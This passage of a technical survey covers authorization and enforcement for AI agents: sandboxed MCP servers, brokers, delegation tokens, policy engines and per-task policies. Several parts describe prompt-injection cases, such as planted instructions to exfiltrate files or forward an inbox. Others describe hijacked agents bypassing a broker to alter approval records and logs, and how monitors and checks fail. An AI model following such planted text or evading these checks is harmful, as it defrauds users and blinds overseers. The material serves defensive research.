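AgentBound and ceLLMate avoid listing routes by putting the check where the routes meet.

Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the user's machine, with the same permissions as the agent. A gateway would see a request for directions go to a map server, but not that server opening a private file or connecting to an unrelated address. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, runs each server, unmodified, in a container that restricts its access to the machine's files and network. The developer declares which capabilities the server needs from a list of 18, adapted largely from Android's app permissions. When the server starts, the user turns each capability into a concrete permission, such as read access to one folder or a connection to one website, and AgentBound blocks everything else.

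Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that documents a codebase using two servers, one for files and one for fetching web pages. An instruction planted in a tool's description tells the model to empty each file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. Even if the model follows the instruction, it can't overwrite the files because the file server can only read the code, and it can't send the contents out because the fetch server can reach only the documentation site. Each call looks legitimate in form, so a gateway would need a rule about these particular arguments to stop it.

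In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added 0.6 milliseconds on average. It cannot stop a server from misusing a permission it has, and it depends on accurate declarations, which few servers have today. Bühler and colleagues used language models to write declarations for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. An error in the rest could break a server or leave it with more access than it needs.

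Browser agents act by clicking and typing, but a click at the same spot on the screen may open an email or delete it. Meng and colleagues therefore check HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to websites. They propose that each site publish a map from requests to their meanings. One request to Amazon, for example, would mean "place order", and a policy could allow it only if the total is at most $50. A language model chooses the policies that fit the user's task, the user confirms them, and they stay fixed for the session.

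To test ceLLMate against a fully hijacked agent, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that tried to carry out an attacker's goals on GitLab, a site for managing code. One goal was to delete a project. The policy allowed only reading and writing issues, which are bug reports and the discussion under them, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. Every attack needed a request that the policy forbade, so the test confirms that blocking works but does not measure how often ceLLMate would miss an attack during real tasks. A secret posted in a permitted comment would have gone through. ceLLMate also does not check WebSockets, a type of connection that some sites use for live updates. Page navigation took 7.25% to 15% longer with ceLLMate.

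### The object checked and the object used

Even when a check covers every route to an action, the facts it relied on can change before the action runs. For example, a supplier's bank details might change while an approved payment waits in a queue. If the payment call names only supplier 118 and the payment service looks up the account, the call looks the same before and after the change. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

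It affects ceLLMate's $50 limit too. Amazon's order request does not contain the total, so ceLLMate copies it from the checkout page before the page disappears. If the agent changes a quantity and orders at once, the copied total may be out of date. Meng and colleagues reduce the risk by slowing down rapid actions so that the page has time to update.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), decides whether to allow an action based on the object itself instead of its name, and then verifies that it is acting on that object. If an agent asks to read `config.txt`, and that file is a link to `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, ZTAC decides whether the agent may read `.env`.

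1. The agent sends a signed request to a *broker*, a separate program that handles files, programs and network connections on its behalf.
2. The broker follows the link, finds `.env`, and notes the number by which the file system identifies that file.
3. It applies the policy to `.env`. The policy requires approval, and the reviewer sees a request to read `.env`, not `config.txt`.
4. When the agent returns with the approval, the broker resolves the name again. If it now leads to another file, the approval does not count.
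5. The broker opens the file one folder at a time, refuses any link on the way, and compares the file's number with the one it noted. If they differ, the read fails.

An approval works once and expires after ten minutes. The same design would suit the payment. The enforcement point would look up supplier 118's account before asking the manager to approve, show her the account number, and have the bank pay only that account.

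ZTAC let two of the 74 attacks succeed, held 14 for review and blocked 58. Both successful attacks sent an altered form of a secret to an address that the policy allowed. When Commey made the broker check names without resolving them, five more attacks succeeded. Ten further trials changed a folder between the check and the use. All ten succeeded when two overlapping protections were both off, and none did when either was on.

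Commey designed both the system and the attacks behind these results, and used scripted requests instead of a working agent. Commey also reports eight flaws found in ZTAC during development. Seven were gaps between a name and the object it refers to, the kind of gap ZTAC is designed to close. In an early version, for example, an approval was tied only to the wording of the request, so it stayed valid after the file behind the name had changed. Commey fixed all eight flaws, but more may remain. One known limit is that writing a file takes two steps, a comparison and a replacement, and another program, such as the developer's editor, could change something between them.

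The protection also prevents some ordinary work. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, eight of them after an approval prompt, but only four of seven complete workflows. The other three needed to start further processes, create a separate Python environment, or use a shorthand for saving changes that ZTAC refuses.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

If an agent has a tool that runs code, its programs may run under the same user account as the harness. They can then change the record of approvals and the log, as well as the agent's own permission rules. An agent can also do damage by accident, for example by deleting a settings file while tidying up a folder.

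Commey measured the difference by running ZTAC's broker without the sandbox around the agent. The broker evaluated the requests it received as well as before, but all ten attacks in which the agent's process bypassed the broker succeeded, including changes to the approval records and the log. All ten failed when the sandbox was in place.

The agent should therefore be able to submit requests but not modify whatever judges them. In ZTAC, the agent's process can connect only to the broker, which opens every file and network connection for it. A payment gateway can apply the same principle by keeping the bank's credential out of the agent's reach. Microsoft's toolkit, by contrast, enforces policy in Python middleware, within the program that runs the agent. The guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* notes that the project's documentation recommends running each agent in a separate container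 for isolation at the operating-system level. Aviatrix's plugin moves enforcement to the network for the same reason. However, firewall rules mostly govern which addresses a program may reach, so the $10,000 limit would still need to be checked elsewhere.

### When the check is down

A separate check can also break separately. If it fails open, actions run without it until someone repairs it. If it fails closed, the company's agents stop. The cheaper choice depends on what the actions can do. Let $N$ be the number of calls during an outage, $p$ the share that the policy would have stopped, $h$ the average harm from one of those, and $c$ the cost of delaying a harmless call. Then

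$$\text{cost of failing open} = N p h, \qquad \text{cost of failing closed} = N (1-p) c$$

Suppose 1,200 calls arrive during a two-hour outage, six of them are fraudulent payments of $9,400 each, and delaying each legitimate call costs $5. Failing open would cost $56,400, and failing closed would cost $5,970. If the six bad calls were calendar mistakes costing $50 each, failing open would cost only $300. With these numbers, failing closed is cheaper once the average harm per bad call exceeds $995.

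The calculation assumes the outage is accidental. If someone disables the check deliberately, $p$ will be higher than on a normal day, and past averages will understate the harm from failing open. A company could make payments and deletions fail closed but let simple look-ups run, provided they cannot bring confidential data into the model's input.

Running the decision point inside the harness removes the network as a source of outages. Help Net Security reports that 99% of decisions in Microsoft's toolkit take less than 0.1 milliseconds. The drawback is that the check sits closer to the agent.

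A single system may stop an action after one kind of failure but not after another. When a user's task is too vague for ceLLMate to choose a policy, it grants no access. When a site's map is incomplete or wrong, the agent has only the protection it would have without ceLLMate. ZTAC will not run an action if it cannot first write the authorization to its log. If it later fails to record the result, ZTAC reports the problem, but the action has already happened.

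Failing closed can block work even when nothing has broken. ZTAC refuses to start any program while a file in the workspace has a second name, because its sandbox rules for programs identify files by name. Repositories copied from another folder on the same machine often contain such files, and an agent working in one can't run any programs until someone removes the extra names. The broker also handles one request at a time, so a slow program in one agent's session delays every other agent that shares the broker. If a harness waits two seconds for the broker's answer and then fails open, actions would run unchecked whenever the broker took longer than that.

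## To whom is a pending action attributed?

The company's $10,000 rule depends only on the amount, which is in the tool call. Many companies also bar people from approving payments they requested. To apply that rule, the enforcement point must identify the requester before it sends the payment to anyone for approval. Attribution therefore has to come before the decision whenever a rule depends on it.

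The attribution has to come from something the model cannot write. If a payment tool had a `requested_by` argument that the model filled in, an attacker could plant a sentence in an email that led the model to enter a manager's name. A credential that the harness or a gateway attaches to the call, such as a signed token, is safer because text in the model's input can't change it.

### Four questions in one log field

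A log entry with a single "user" field could be answering any of four questions:

- *Which software is acting?* Here it is the accounts agent, running as a particular program with particular tools.
- *For which person?* The agent is working for the employee who asked it to pay the month's invoices.
- *Under whose grant?* The company lets the employee pay suppliers, and the employee passes part of that authority to the agent.
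- *Who answers for the result?* If the money goes to a fraudster, the company has lost it, but the fault may lie with the employee, the manager or the agent's developer.

The person who asks for an action is often not the person who authorized it. A temp may ask for a payment under a grant from the finance director, and an agent that runs every night acts without anyone asking that night, though somebody set it up. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which passes on part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or expands the grant. The manager's consent to the $12,400 payment is an approval of that payment only, so the agent can't use it for the next one.

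### What the bank sees

The bank knows only what the credential on the request contains.

| Credential | What the bank can tell | What it cannot tell | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | The employee's account is paying | Whether the employee or the agent sent the request | Lock the employee out too |
| A shared service key | Some program of the company's is paying | Which agent, and for whom | Stop every agent that uses the key |
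| A token naming employee and agent | The accounts agent is paying for this employee | Whether the employee wanted this payment | Withdraw this agent's access |

With either of the first two credentials, the bank could not apply a rule such as "agents may not pay an account added today, but employees may". Both credentials are common because of the design of OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give an application access to an account at another service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and one application passes the authority to one service. An agent that works overnight and hands tasks to other agents meets neither condition. Developers who use OAuth unmodified end up letting the agent replay the user's token or giving it a broad, permanent key, and either way nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

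Some services require no credential. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found none had authentication. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

### Naming the software and the person

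A token that names both the employee and the agent requires proof of both identities. The agent's proof is a *workload identity*, a credential for a running program. A program requesting its first credential has nothing to authenticate with, so in systems such as SPIFFE, the platform that runs the program confirms its identity and issues a short-lived certificate. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this first credential only identify the program, and that the authority to act be granted separately, after a check of the user, the policy and the requested call. Otherwise, anyone who stole the first credential could use it to make payments.

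The second step is OAuth token exchange:

1. The employee logs in to the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, and receives one.
2. The agent sends the server the employee's token and its own workload credential, and asks for a token to use at the bank.
3. The server verifies both and checks whether this agent may make payments for this employee.
4. It issues a new token with the employee in a field called `sub`, for subject, and the agent in a field called `act`, for actor. The token also has an expiry time and a *scope*, the list of permitted operations.
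5. The agent attaches this token to the payment, and the bank can apply its rules to either name.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends putting both the user's and the agent's identities in the token because this creates an auditable link between them from the first step. The identities don't show what the task was, and a scope such as "send payments" doesn't specify a supplier, amount or reason. Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension to OAuth, can add structured details such as an account and a sum, but somebody still has to translate "pay this month's invoices" into those details.

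*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) has the user sign the permission personally. The design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third, a *delegation token* signed by the user, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The bank checks that the references are valid before it grants access. This proves that someone holding the employee's key granted this agent these powers. The design assumes that the employee controls the key and understood the permission, and that the bank trusts whoever issued the other two tokens.

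### Passing on less than one received

Suppose the accounts agent gives part of its work to a second agent, which only has to read invoices. With ordinary OAuth, the accounts agent can't narrow its own token and has to request a narrower one from the authorization server. If the second agent belongs to another company, that company's server may have no arrangement with the first company's. Many developers would find it easier to pass on the full token.

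Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets whoever holds a token narrow it without contacting a server. The token is a chain of signed blocks. Adapted to the payment example, it would grow like this:

1. The employee's system signs the first block, which allows reading invoices and making payments up to $10,000. The block also sets an expiry time and the number of times agents may pass the token on.
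2. The accounts agent adds and signs a second block, which names the invoice reader, allows only reading, and states the purpose.
3. The invoice reader sends the whole chain with each request. The receiving service verifies every signature and applies every block's limits.

If the invoice reader added a block that allowed payments, the service would reject the chain because an earlier block forbids them. The invoice reader can't remove the earlier block, since the signatures link the blocks together. Macaroons, an older design, allow permissions to be narrowed in the same way but rely on a shared secret, so any service that can check a token can also forge one.

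Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, including widening the scope, reusing an expired token and altering the token's text. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but they have no rule against passing a token on too many times or leaving the purpose blank. The result mainly confirms that AIP applies its own rules. A blank purpose is easy to detect, but AIP would accept a false one. The checks took 2.35 milliseconds in a two-agent task that lasted 2.75 seconds, so the delay was negligible.

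AIP proves who passed authority to whom and that no step widened it. It assumes that private keys stay secret and that the receiving service performs the checks. It does not stop an agent from misusing the authority it has. For example, a token can contain a spending limit, but AIP does not add up what the agent spends, so several smaller payments could together exceed the limit. AIP's first version has no working system for cancelling tokens early and relies on token lifetimes of under an hour. Prakash tested it on a single machine, not in production.

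### Leaving the credential with an intermediary

An attacker who steals a token can use it until it expires. A company can avoid this by never giving the agent the bank's credential, as with the payment gateway in the previous section. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems built this way. MiniScope makes requests for the agent during a session without exposing a reusable credential to it. SUDP ties the credential to a single operation. The user approves a standardized description of the operation, and a custodian holding the credential checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself.

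This protects the credential, but a hijacked agent can still ask the custodian for a harmful payment. The bank also now receives the custodian's credential, so unless the custodian forwards the names of the employee and the agent, the bank can identify them no better than it could with a shared key. The custodian's log would then be the only record of who was behind each payment.

### Contact between agents with different owners

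A supplier's invoicing agent might want to contact the accounts agent directly, and the employee needs some way to decide which outside agents to accept. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, put that decision in a contact policy that each user writes for each agent:

1. Users prove their identity to a central service, the Provider, and register their agents there with signed details.
2. The contact policy lists which agents may make contact and how many one-time keys each may receive. In one example, calendar agents at a company get 10 keys, but Alice's gets 15 because a more specific rule covers it.
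3. An agent that wants to make contact asks the Provider, which checks the policy and releases one key.
4. The two agents use that key to compute a shared secret. The receiving agent then issues a token that is tied to the caller, with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The caller attaches the token to its requests, which go straight to the other agent.

SAGA proves that a verified person registered the calling agent and that the receiving agent's owner allowed the contact. It assumes that the Provider follows the rules, though the Provider may try to learn from the traffic, and that attackers cannot register agents in someone else's name. If an attacker takes over a properly registered agent, the agent keeps its identity, and the limits on its tokens only reduce how long it can do damage. When an owner blocks an agent, the Provider stops releasing keys to it, but any token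 the agent already has may work until it expires, unless the receiving agent refuses it.

The policy also controls only whether one agent may contact another, not what it sends. A supplier's agent that is allowed to send invoices could send a false one, so the accounts agent would still need a payment rule to catch it.

### Withdrawing one delegation of several

An agent can receive authority from more than one source. Suppose the accounts agent and a purchasing agent both delegate to the same invoice reader, which delegates translation to a fourth agent. The accounts department then withdraws its delegation. Stopping the invoice reader and the translator would disrupt purchasing, which still relies on them.

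Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for who should lose authority. They treat the agents as points in a graph $G$ and each delegation as an arrow between two points. $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to an original source of authority. If $e$ is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose authority are

$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

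These are the agents that lose all authority when $e$ is removed. In the example the set is empty, because the invoice reader and the translator still have a route through purchasing.

Simpler methods can stop too many agents or too few. Cancelling everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would stop both agents. Cancelling only within one's own organization can miss an agent at another company whose authority came solely through that delegation. When several delegations are withdrawn at once, their effects must be calculated together. If accounts and purchasing both withdraw, both agents should stop, although neither withdrawal alone would stop them. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs and found that calculating each withdrawal separately and combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

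Liu and colleagues also ran workflows in LangGraph, a common agent framework. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another source of authority, cancelling everything downstream always stopped the agent, and VERA never did. That result follows from the definition, so the test shows mainly that the software and signatures work. Because they designed the workflows themselves, the test can't show how often agents share authority in practice. The 47 workflow graphs they extracted from public LangGraph applications offer a hint, since 31 had a step that more than one other step leads to, but these graphs show the order of work, not grants of authority.

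VERA lets an outside party use signed records to determine which agents have lost authority, given the withdrawals that party has received. It assumes that organizations do not sign contradictory records. VERA does not deliver the withdrawals, so an agent may keep working until the withdrawal arrives.

The formula also requires only one surviving route, which does not suit the $12,400 payment. That payment needs both the employee's request and the manager's consent, so withdrawing either should stop it. Liu and colleagues say such policies need a different formula, as do policies that tie authority to a particular route. Under the original formula, the invoice reader could use the authority it still has from purchasing to finish the accounts department's cancelled job.

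### What cloud identity systems leave out

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and derived seven requirements for authorizing agents' actions. They then rated three set-ups against these requirements, including Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building and running agents.

| Requirement | In the payment example | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to a verified chain of principals | The bank can trace the call to the agent and the employee | Substantial, but without the person |
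| Explicit delegation | The grant states operations, recipients, period and purpose | Partial: named actions, no task |
| Narrowing at every step | A subagent gets no more than the agent had | None |
| Limits on combined information | Permitted look-ups may not add up to a forbidden disclosure | None |
| Validity over time | Authority ends when the task ends | Substantial, but by the clock |
| An independent check on every call | Software outside the model can refuse the payment | Substantial |
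| A tamper-resistant record | The agent cannot rewrite the log | Substantial |

The ratings are based on Amazon's documentation, not on tests of a running system, but they show a specific gap. A Bedrock agent runs under a *service role*, an identity with a fixed set of permissions. Amazon can verify the role and check every call against its permissions. But a role that may call the payment function may call it whether the agent is paying invoices or answering a question about them, and whether an employee or a temp started the agent. When the agent calls another agent, it uses the role's permissions, not a subset of the permissions the user granted. Surapani and colleagues report that Google's and Microsoft's cloud systems follow the same pattern.

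The same paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500, and a subagent that then tries to charge $847. Existing systems can verify the subagent and check the amount against the limit. But they have no standard way to carry the chain of delegation from the user to the subagent, to express how "cheapest flight" became "charge $847", or to withdraw the payment authority if the user cancels halfway.

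Of the two main gaps, the one in preserving the chain looks easier to close, because AIP already has a working format and mainly lacks adoption. Binding a credential to a task is harder. The task starts as a sentence, and its machine-readable version has to be narrow enough to block the wrong payment but loose enough to let the agent find a flight. If the agent's own model writes that version, a planted instruction could widen what it permits.

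### Inside a subagent

A *subagent* is an agent started by another agent, the orchestrator, to do part of a task. It usually begins with an empty conversation, and the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would be. Suppose the employee asks, "Why hasn't this supplier been paid?" The orchestrator finds the unpaid invoice and tells a subagent, "Pay this supplier $9,400." A check inside the subagent that looks for the user's consent will find a clear instruction to pay, although the employee only asked a question.

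Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model judges actions in place of the user, faces this problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check at each end of the handoff. When the orchestrator delegates work, the judging model compares the instruction with what the user asked for and can deny the delegation. This is the best time to catch the unrequested payment, because the user's question and the orchestrator's instruction are both still available to compare. The subagent's own actions are then judged in the same way as the orchestrator's, but with the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's.

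The second check comes when the subagent finishes. A subagent that started with a harmless task may have read a web page with planted instructions, so the judging model reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, Anthropic adds a warning to the results and still passes them to the orchestrator. The warning may keep the orchestrator from acting on bad results, but it can't undo a payment the subagent has already made. Only the check at delegation counts as control under the three tests. Anthropic doesn't report separate error rates for the two checks.

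A chain of narrowing tokens would stop some of the same actions. If the employee's question produced a token that allowed only reading, the subagent could not pay, however the orchestrator worded its instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe an attack that succeeds because this limit is lost. A user lets an agent summarize invoices from an inbox, a message in the inbox contains a payment request, and the agent passes the request to a finance subagent without the read-only restriction. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. But if the employee had asked the agent to pay some of the month's invoices, the token would have to allow payments, and only a check on meaning could detect that this payment was not among them.

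### Where the standards stand

No published standard covers the whole path from the user's request to the final action. Surapani and colleagues list the status of each document on 16 August 2026. OAuth 2.0, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests are finished IETF standards. OAuth 2.1, which MCP's authorization rules build on, was still a draft, with submission for final review planned for December. MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 tightened those rules and added a way for an agent to start with narrow access and request more when an operation needs it. The revision covers only the connection between a client and a server, so it doesn't preserve the chain of delegation from one agent to another.

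The most relevant IETF draft is AIMS, on authentication and authorization for AI agents. It requires systems to preserve the user's context through each delegation and keep it for audit. The version of 6 July 2026 was an individual submission, meaning no IETF working group had adopted it. Prakash found only a placeholder for the authorization section in an earlier version.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) is a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth. It would require services to validate the entire delegation chain, and each step in the chain would have to reduce the scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage; its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper that lists authentication and audit among the gaps and calls for logs that agents cannot tamper with. A company that wants verifiable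 chains today has to choose an early design such as AIP and persuade the services it uses to accept it.

### A signature and a responsible person

Even a complete chain answers only the first three of the four questions. Surapani and colleagues note that cryptography can prove that the holder of a key signed something, but not that a person understood and intended the effect. If an employee signs a grant to "pay this month's invoices" and an agent uses it to pay a fraudster, the chain leads from that payment back to the employee's key, even though the employee never intended the payment.

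Whether the employee is to blame depends on facts outside the chain, such as whether the change of bank details looked suspicious and whether the company had trained its staff to check. The company may be more at fault for giving the agent a payment tool, or the developer for overstating how well the agent resists planted instructions. A missing signature doesn't clear anyone of blame, since a company that gave all its agents one shared key chose not to know which one was acting. The manager's position depends on what the approval screen displayed. If it showed only "supplier 118, $12,400", her signature proves only that she agreed to pay that supplier that amount, and she can fairly object that nobody showed her the new account.

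## How do written rules decide a single action?

Once a payment carries the names of the employee and the agent, the decision point can apply the company's rules to it. A policy engine, which is ordinary software and doesn't need a language model, reads the facts about the call, finds the matching rules, and combines them in a fixed order. The same facts and rules always produce the same outcome, even when that outcome is wrong, so an auditor can repeat the decision later.

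### Three rules and three payments

Suppose the company writes three rules for its payment tool:

```
permit pay_supplier
    when requester.role is "accounts payable"
    and  account is the supplier's account in the register

forbid pay_supplier
    when supplier.status is "suspended"

hold pay_supplier
    when amount > 10000
    and  no manager has consented
```

The engine receives a structured record, not the conversation. The supplier, account and amount come from the model's tool call. The requester's role comes from the staff directory, and the supplier's status and registered account come from the supplier register, so the model can't write either. The engine then works through four steps:

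1. If any forbid rule matches, deny.
2. If no permit rule matches, deny.
3. If any hold rule matches, hold.
4. Otherwise, allow.

An employee in accounts payable requests all three of these payments, each to the supplier's registered account:

| Payment | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Hold rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $640 to supplier 118 | Matches | No match | No match | Allow |
| $640 to supplier 204, which is suspended | Matches | Matches | No match | Deny |
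| $12,400 to supplier 118 | Matches | No match | Matches | Hold |

The payment to supplier 204 matches two conflicting rules, and the prohibition applies because the engine checks it first. The company can therefore suspend a supplier without editing every rule that permits payments. When the manager consents to the $12,400 payment, the engine evaluates it again with her consent in the record. The hold rule no longer matches, and the payment goes out.

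The order of steps 2 and 3 matters too. If a temp requested the $12,400 payment, the hold rule would match but the permit rule would not. If the steps were swapped, the manager would have to review a payment that the engine would deny anyway.

### Cedar and Rego

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, has most of this procedure built in. A request consists of a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which correspond to XACML's four inputs. Every policy either permits or forbids. Cedar denies a request that no permit policy matches, and one matching forbid policy overrides any number of permits. The order of the policies does not matter, so adding a permit below a forbid policy cannot cancel it.

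Cedar returns only allow or deny, so an enforcement point that also needs to hold calls can query Cedar twice. It first sends the $12,400 payment without the manager's consent, and Cedar denies it. It then sends the same payment with the consent filled in. If Cedar allows that version, only the consent is missing, and the enforcement point holds the call. Cedar denies both versions of a payment to the suspended supplier, so there is no reason to ask the manager.

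Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, leaves more decisions to the policy author. A Rego policy reads a structured document and computes a value, which can be true, false or something else, such as "hold". It denies by default and gives prohibitions precedence only if the author writes it that way. If two rules assign different values to the same result, Rego reports an error, and the enforcement point has to block the action.

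In both languages, a rule that restricts actions can stop working without anyone noticing. If the payment tool's developer renames `amount` to `total`, the $10,000 rule refers to a missing field. In Rego, a condition on a missing field normally doesn't match. In Cedar, it causes an error, and Cedar skips the policy. The permit rule still matches in both cases because it doesn't mention the amount. Cedar can catch many such errors in advance if the company checks its policies against a description of the tool's fields. A safer design puts the limit inside the permit rule, so that it matches only when the amount is at most $10,000 or a manager has consented. A missing amount then leads to a denial.

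Amazon uses Cedar for agents in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, which it previewed in December 2025. The enforcement point is a gateway between agents and their tools. For each call, the gateway passes Cedar the user's identity from a token, the tool's name and the arguments, so a policy can let a particular user issue refunds only below $200. Administrators can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English and have a model draft it. Amazon then checks the draft against the tools' actual fields and looks for rules that would allow everything or nothing. A log-only mode provides the dry run described earlier. Like any gateway, it can't check calls that reach a tool by another route.

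### Rules written in advance

Most tests of written rules for agents come from research systems such as *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which builds each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is the pending transfer, the check is whether Bob is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user, which puts the transfer on hold. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action, or send the model back to reconsider. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule applies to, so it protects only against dangers that someone has anticipated.

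Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. They wrote the rules from descriptions of those same risks. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs, or 79%. They claim over 90%. The share reaches 91% without two categories, whose 58 programs did not contain the requested flaw.

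The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless. So about one interruption in six was unnecessary, even though every program came from a risky instruction. The proportion would probably be higher for ordinary programming, which the test did not include.

The second test measured how the rules affected a household robot's ordinary work. Without rules, the robot completed between 0% and 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it completed none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule prevented 96 of the 250 dangerous cases by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet.

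Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules for the robot. About 96% of the actions these rules stopped were dangerous, but the rules stopped only 71% of all dangerous actions. The paper also describes the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the 71% figure. In a third test, on self-driving cars, handwritten rules prevented a violation in all eight scenarios, and o1's rules did so in five.

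### A policy for each task

Rules written in advance have to allow for every task the agent might receive, so, like Bedrock's service roles, they permit payments even when the employee has only asked a question. A narrower policy would depend on the request, but writing one by hand for every request would be tedious. Two research systems have a language model write the policy, then use ordinary software to decide whether each call may run.

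*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses rules that permit or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. For each call, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules first, then its permit rules, and blocks the call if nothing matches. When it blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or return a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to try something else. A company can add fixed rules that Progent checks before the ones the model writes, so the model can't override a fixed prohibition, but it also can't narrow a fixed permission.

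The difficulty is that an agent often learns what a task requires only after it starts. Shi and colleagues follow one task through several versions of its policy:

1. The user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
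3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model now restricts posting to that name, which narrows the policy and takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule that permits sending email, the proposal is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The agent's attempt to forward the inbox then matches no rule, so Progent blocks it.

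The model doesn't judge whether its own proposal is an expansion. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for any call that the new policy $P'$ would allow and the old policy $P$ would not. If an update raises the payment limit from $10,000 to $15,000, the solver might find a payment of $11,000, and the update would need approval. An update that removed ten permissions and added one would also need approval. Only updates that allow nothing new can therefore take effect without approval.

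Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

In these tests, however, the approver accepted every expansion. The researchers chose this setting to represent a careless user. It makes the low rates more impressive, but it also means the approval step contributed nothing to them. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could control. When Shi and colleagues kept that policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. With a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, none did, though the researchers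 assumed a reviewer who would never grant unrestricted access to the payment tool. That reviewer would have had few expansions to check, since they made up only 6% of updates.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a planted instruction could lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The approval step addresses the second problem if the approver is careful, but it doesn't fix an initial policy that was too broad, because later policies can stay just as broad.

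*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy-writing model away from the attacker's text. Before the agent starts, the model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. For "Pay my Acme invoice", it writes a policy that lets the agent read the list of invoices and then pay Acme an amount from that list. The model can write this policy before the amount is known because Sapien's rules can refer to the results of earlier calls. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do page, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and has the model fill it once the agent has fetched the page. An attacker who can edit the page can then influence the policy, but could just as well add a task to the list.

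Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler policy, also written by a model for each task, that only listed the allowed tools. They assumed the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They didn't run attacks and count how many worked.

| Attacks ruled out | List of tools | Sapien |
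|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs. Restricting which tools the agent can use can't block such an attack without also blocking the task. Sapien can sometimes restrict the tools' arguments instead, but it still left about a third of the attacks possible. Most of those attacks did harm through the content of a file or message, such as an interview summary that turned a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. A rule can specify the file's name and location, but it can't easily determine whether the summary is honest.

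These percentages look worse than Progent's, but the tests measure different things. Some attacks on Progent's agents failed because the agent's own model didn't follow the injected instructions, whereas a model's resistance doesn't improve Sapien's results.

The agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks, four models together finished 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without any policy. Whether an agent recovered from a refusal depended on the task. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry, usually by correcting the call. On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed, mostly because Sapien blocked the one change the user wanted and the agent had no other way to make it.

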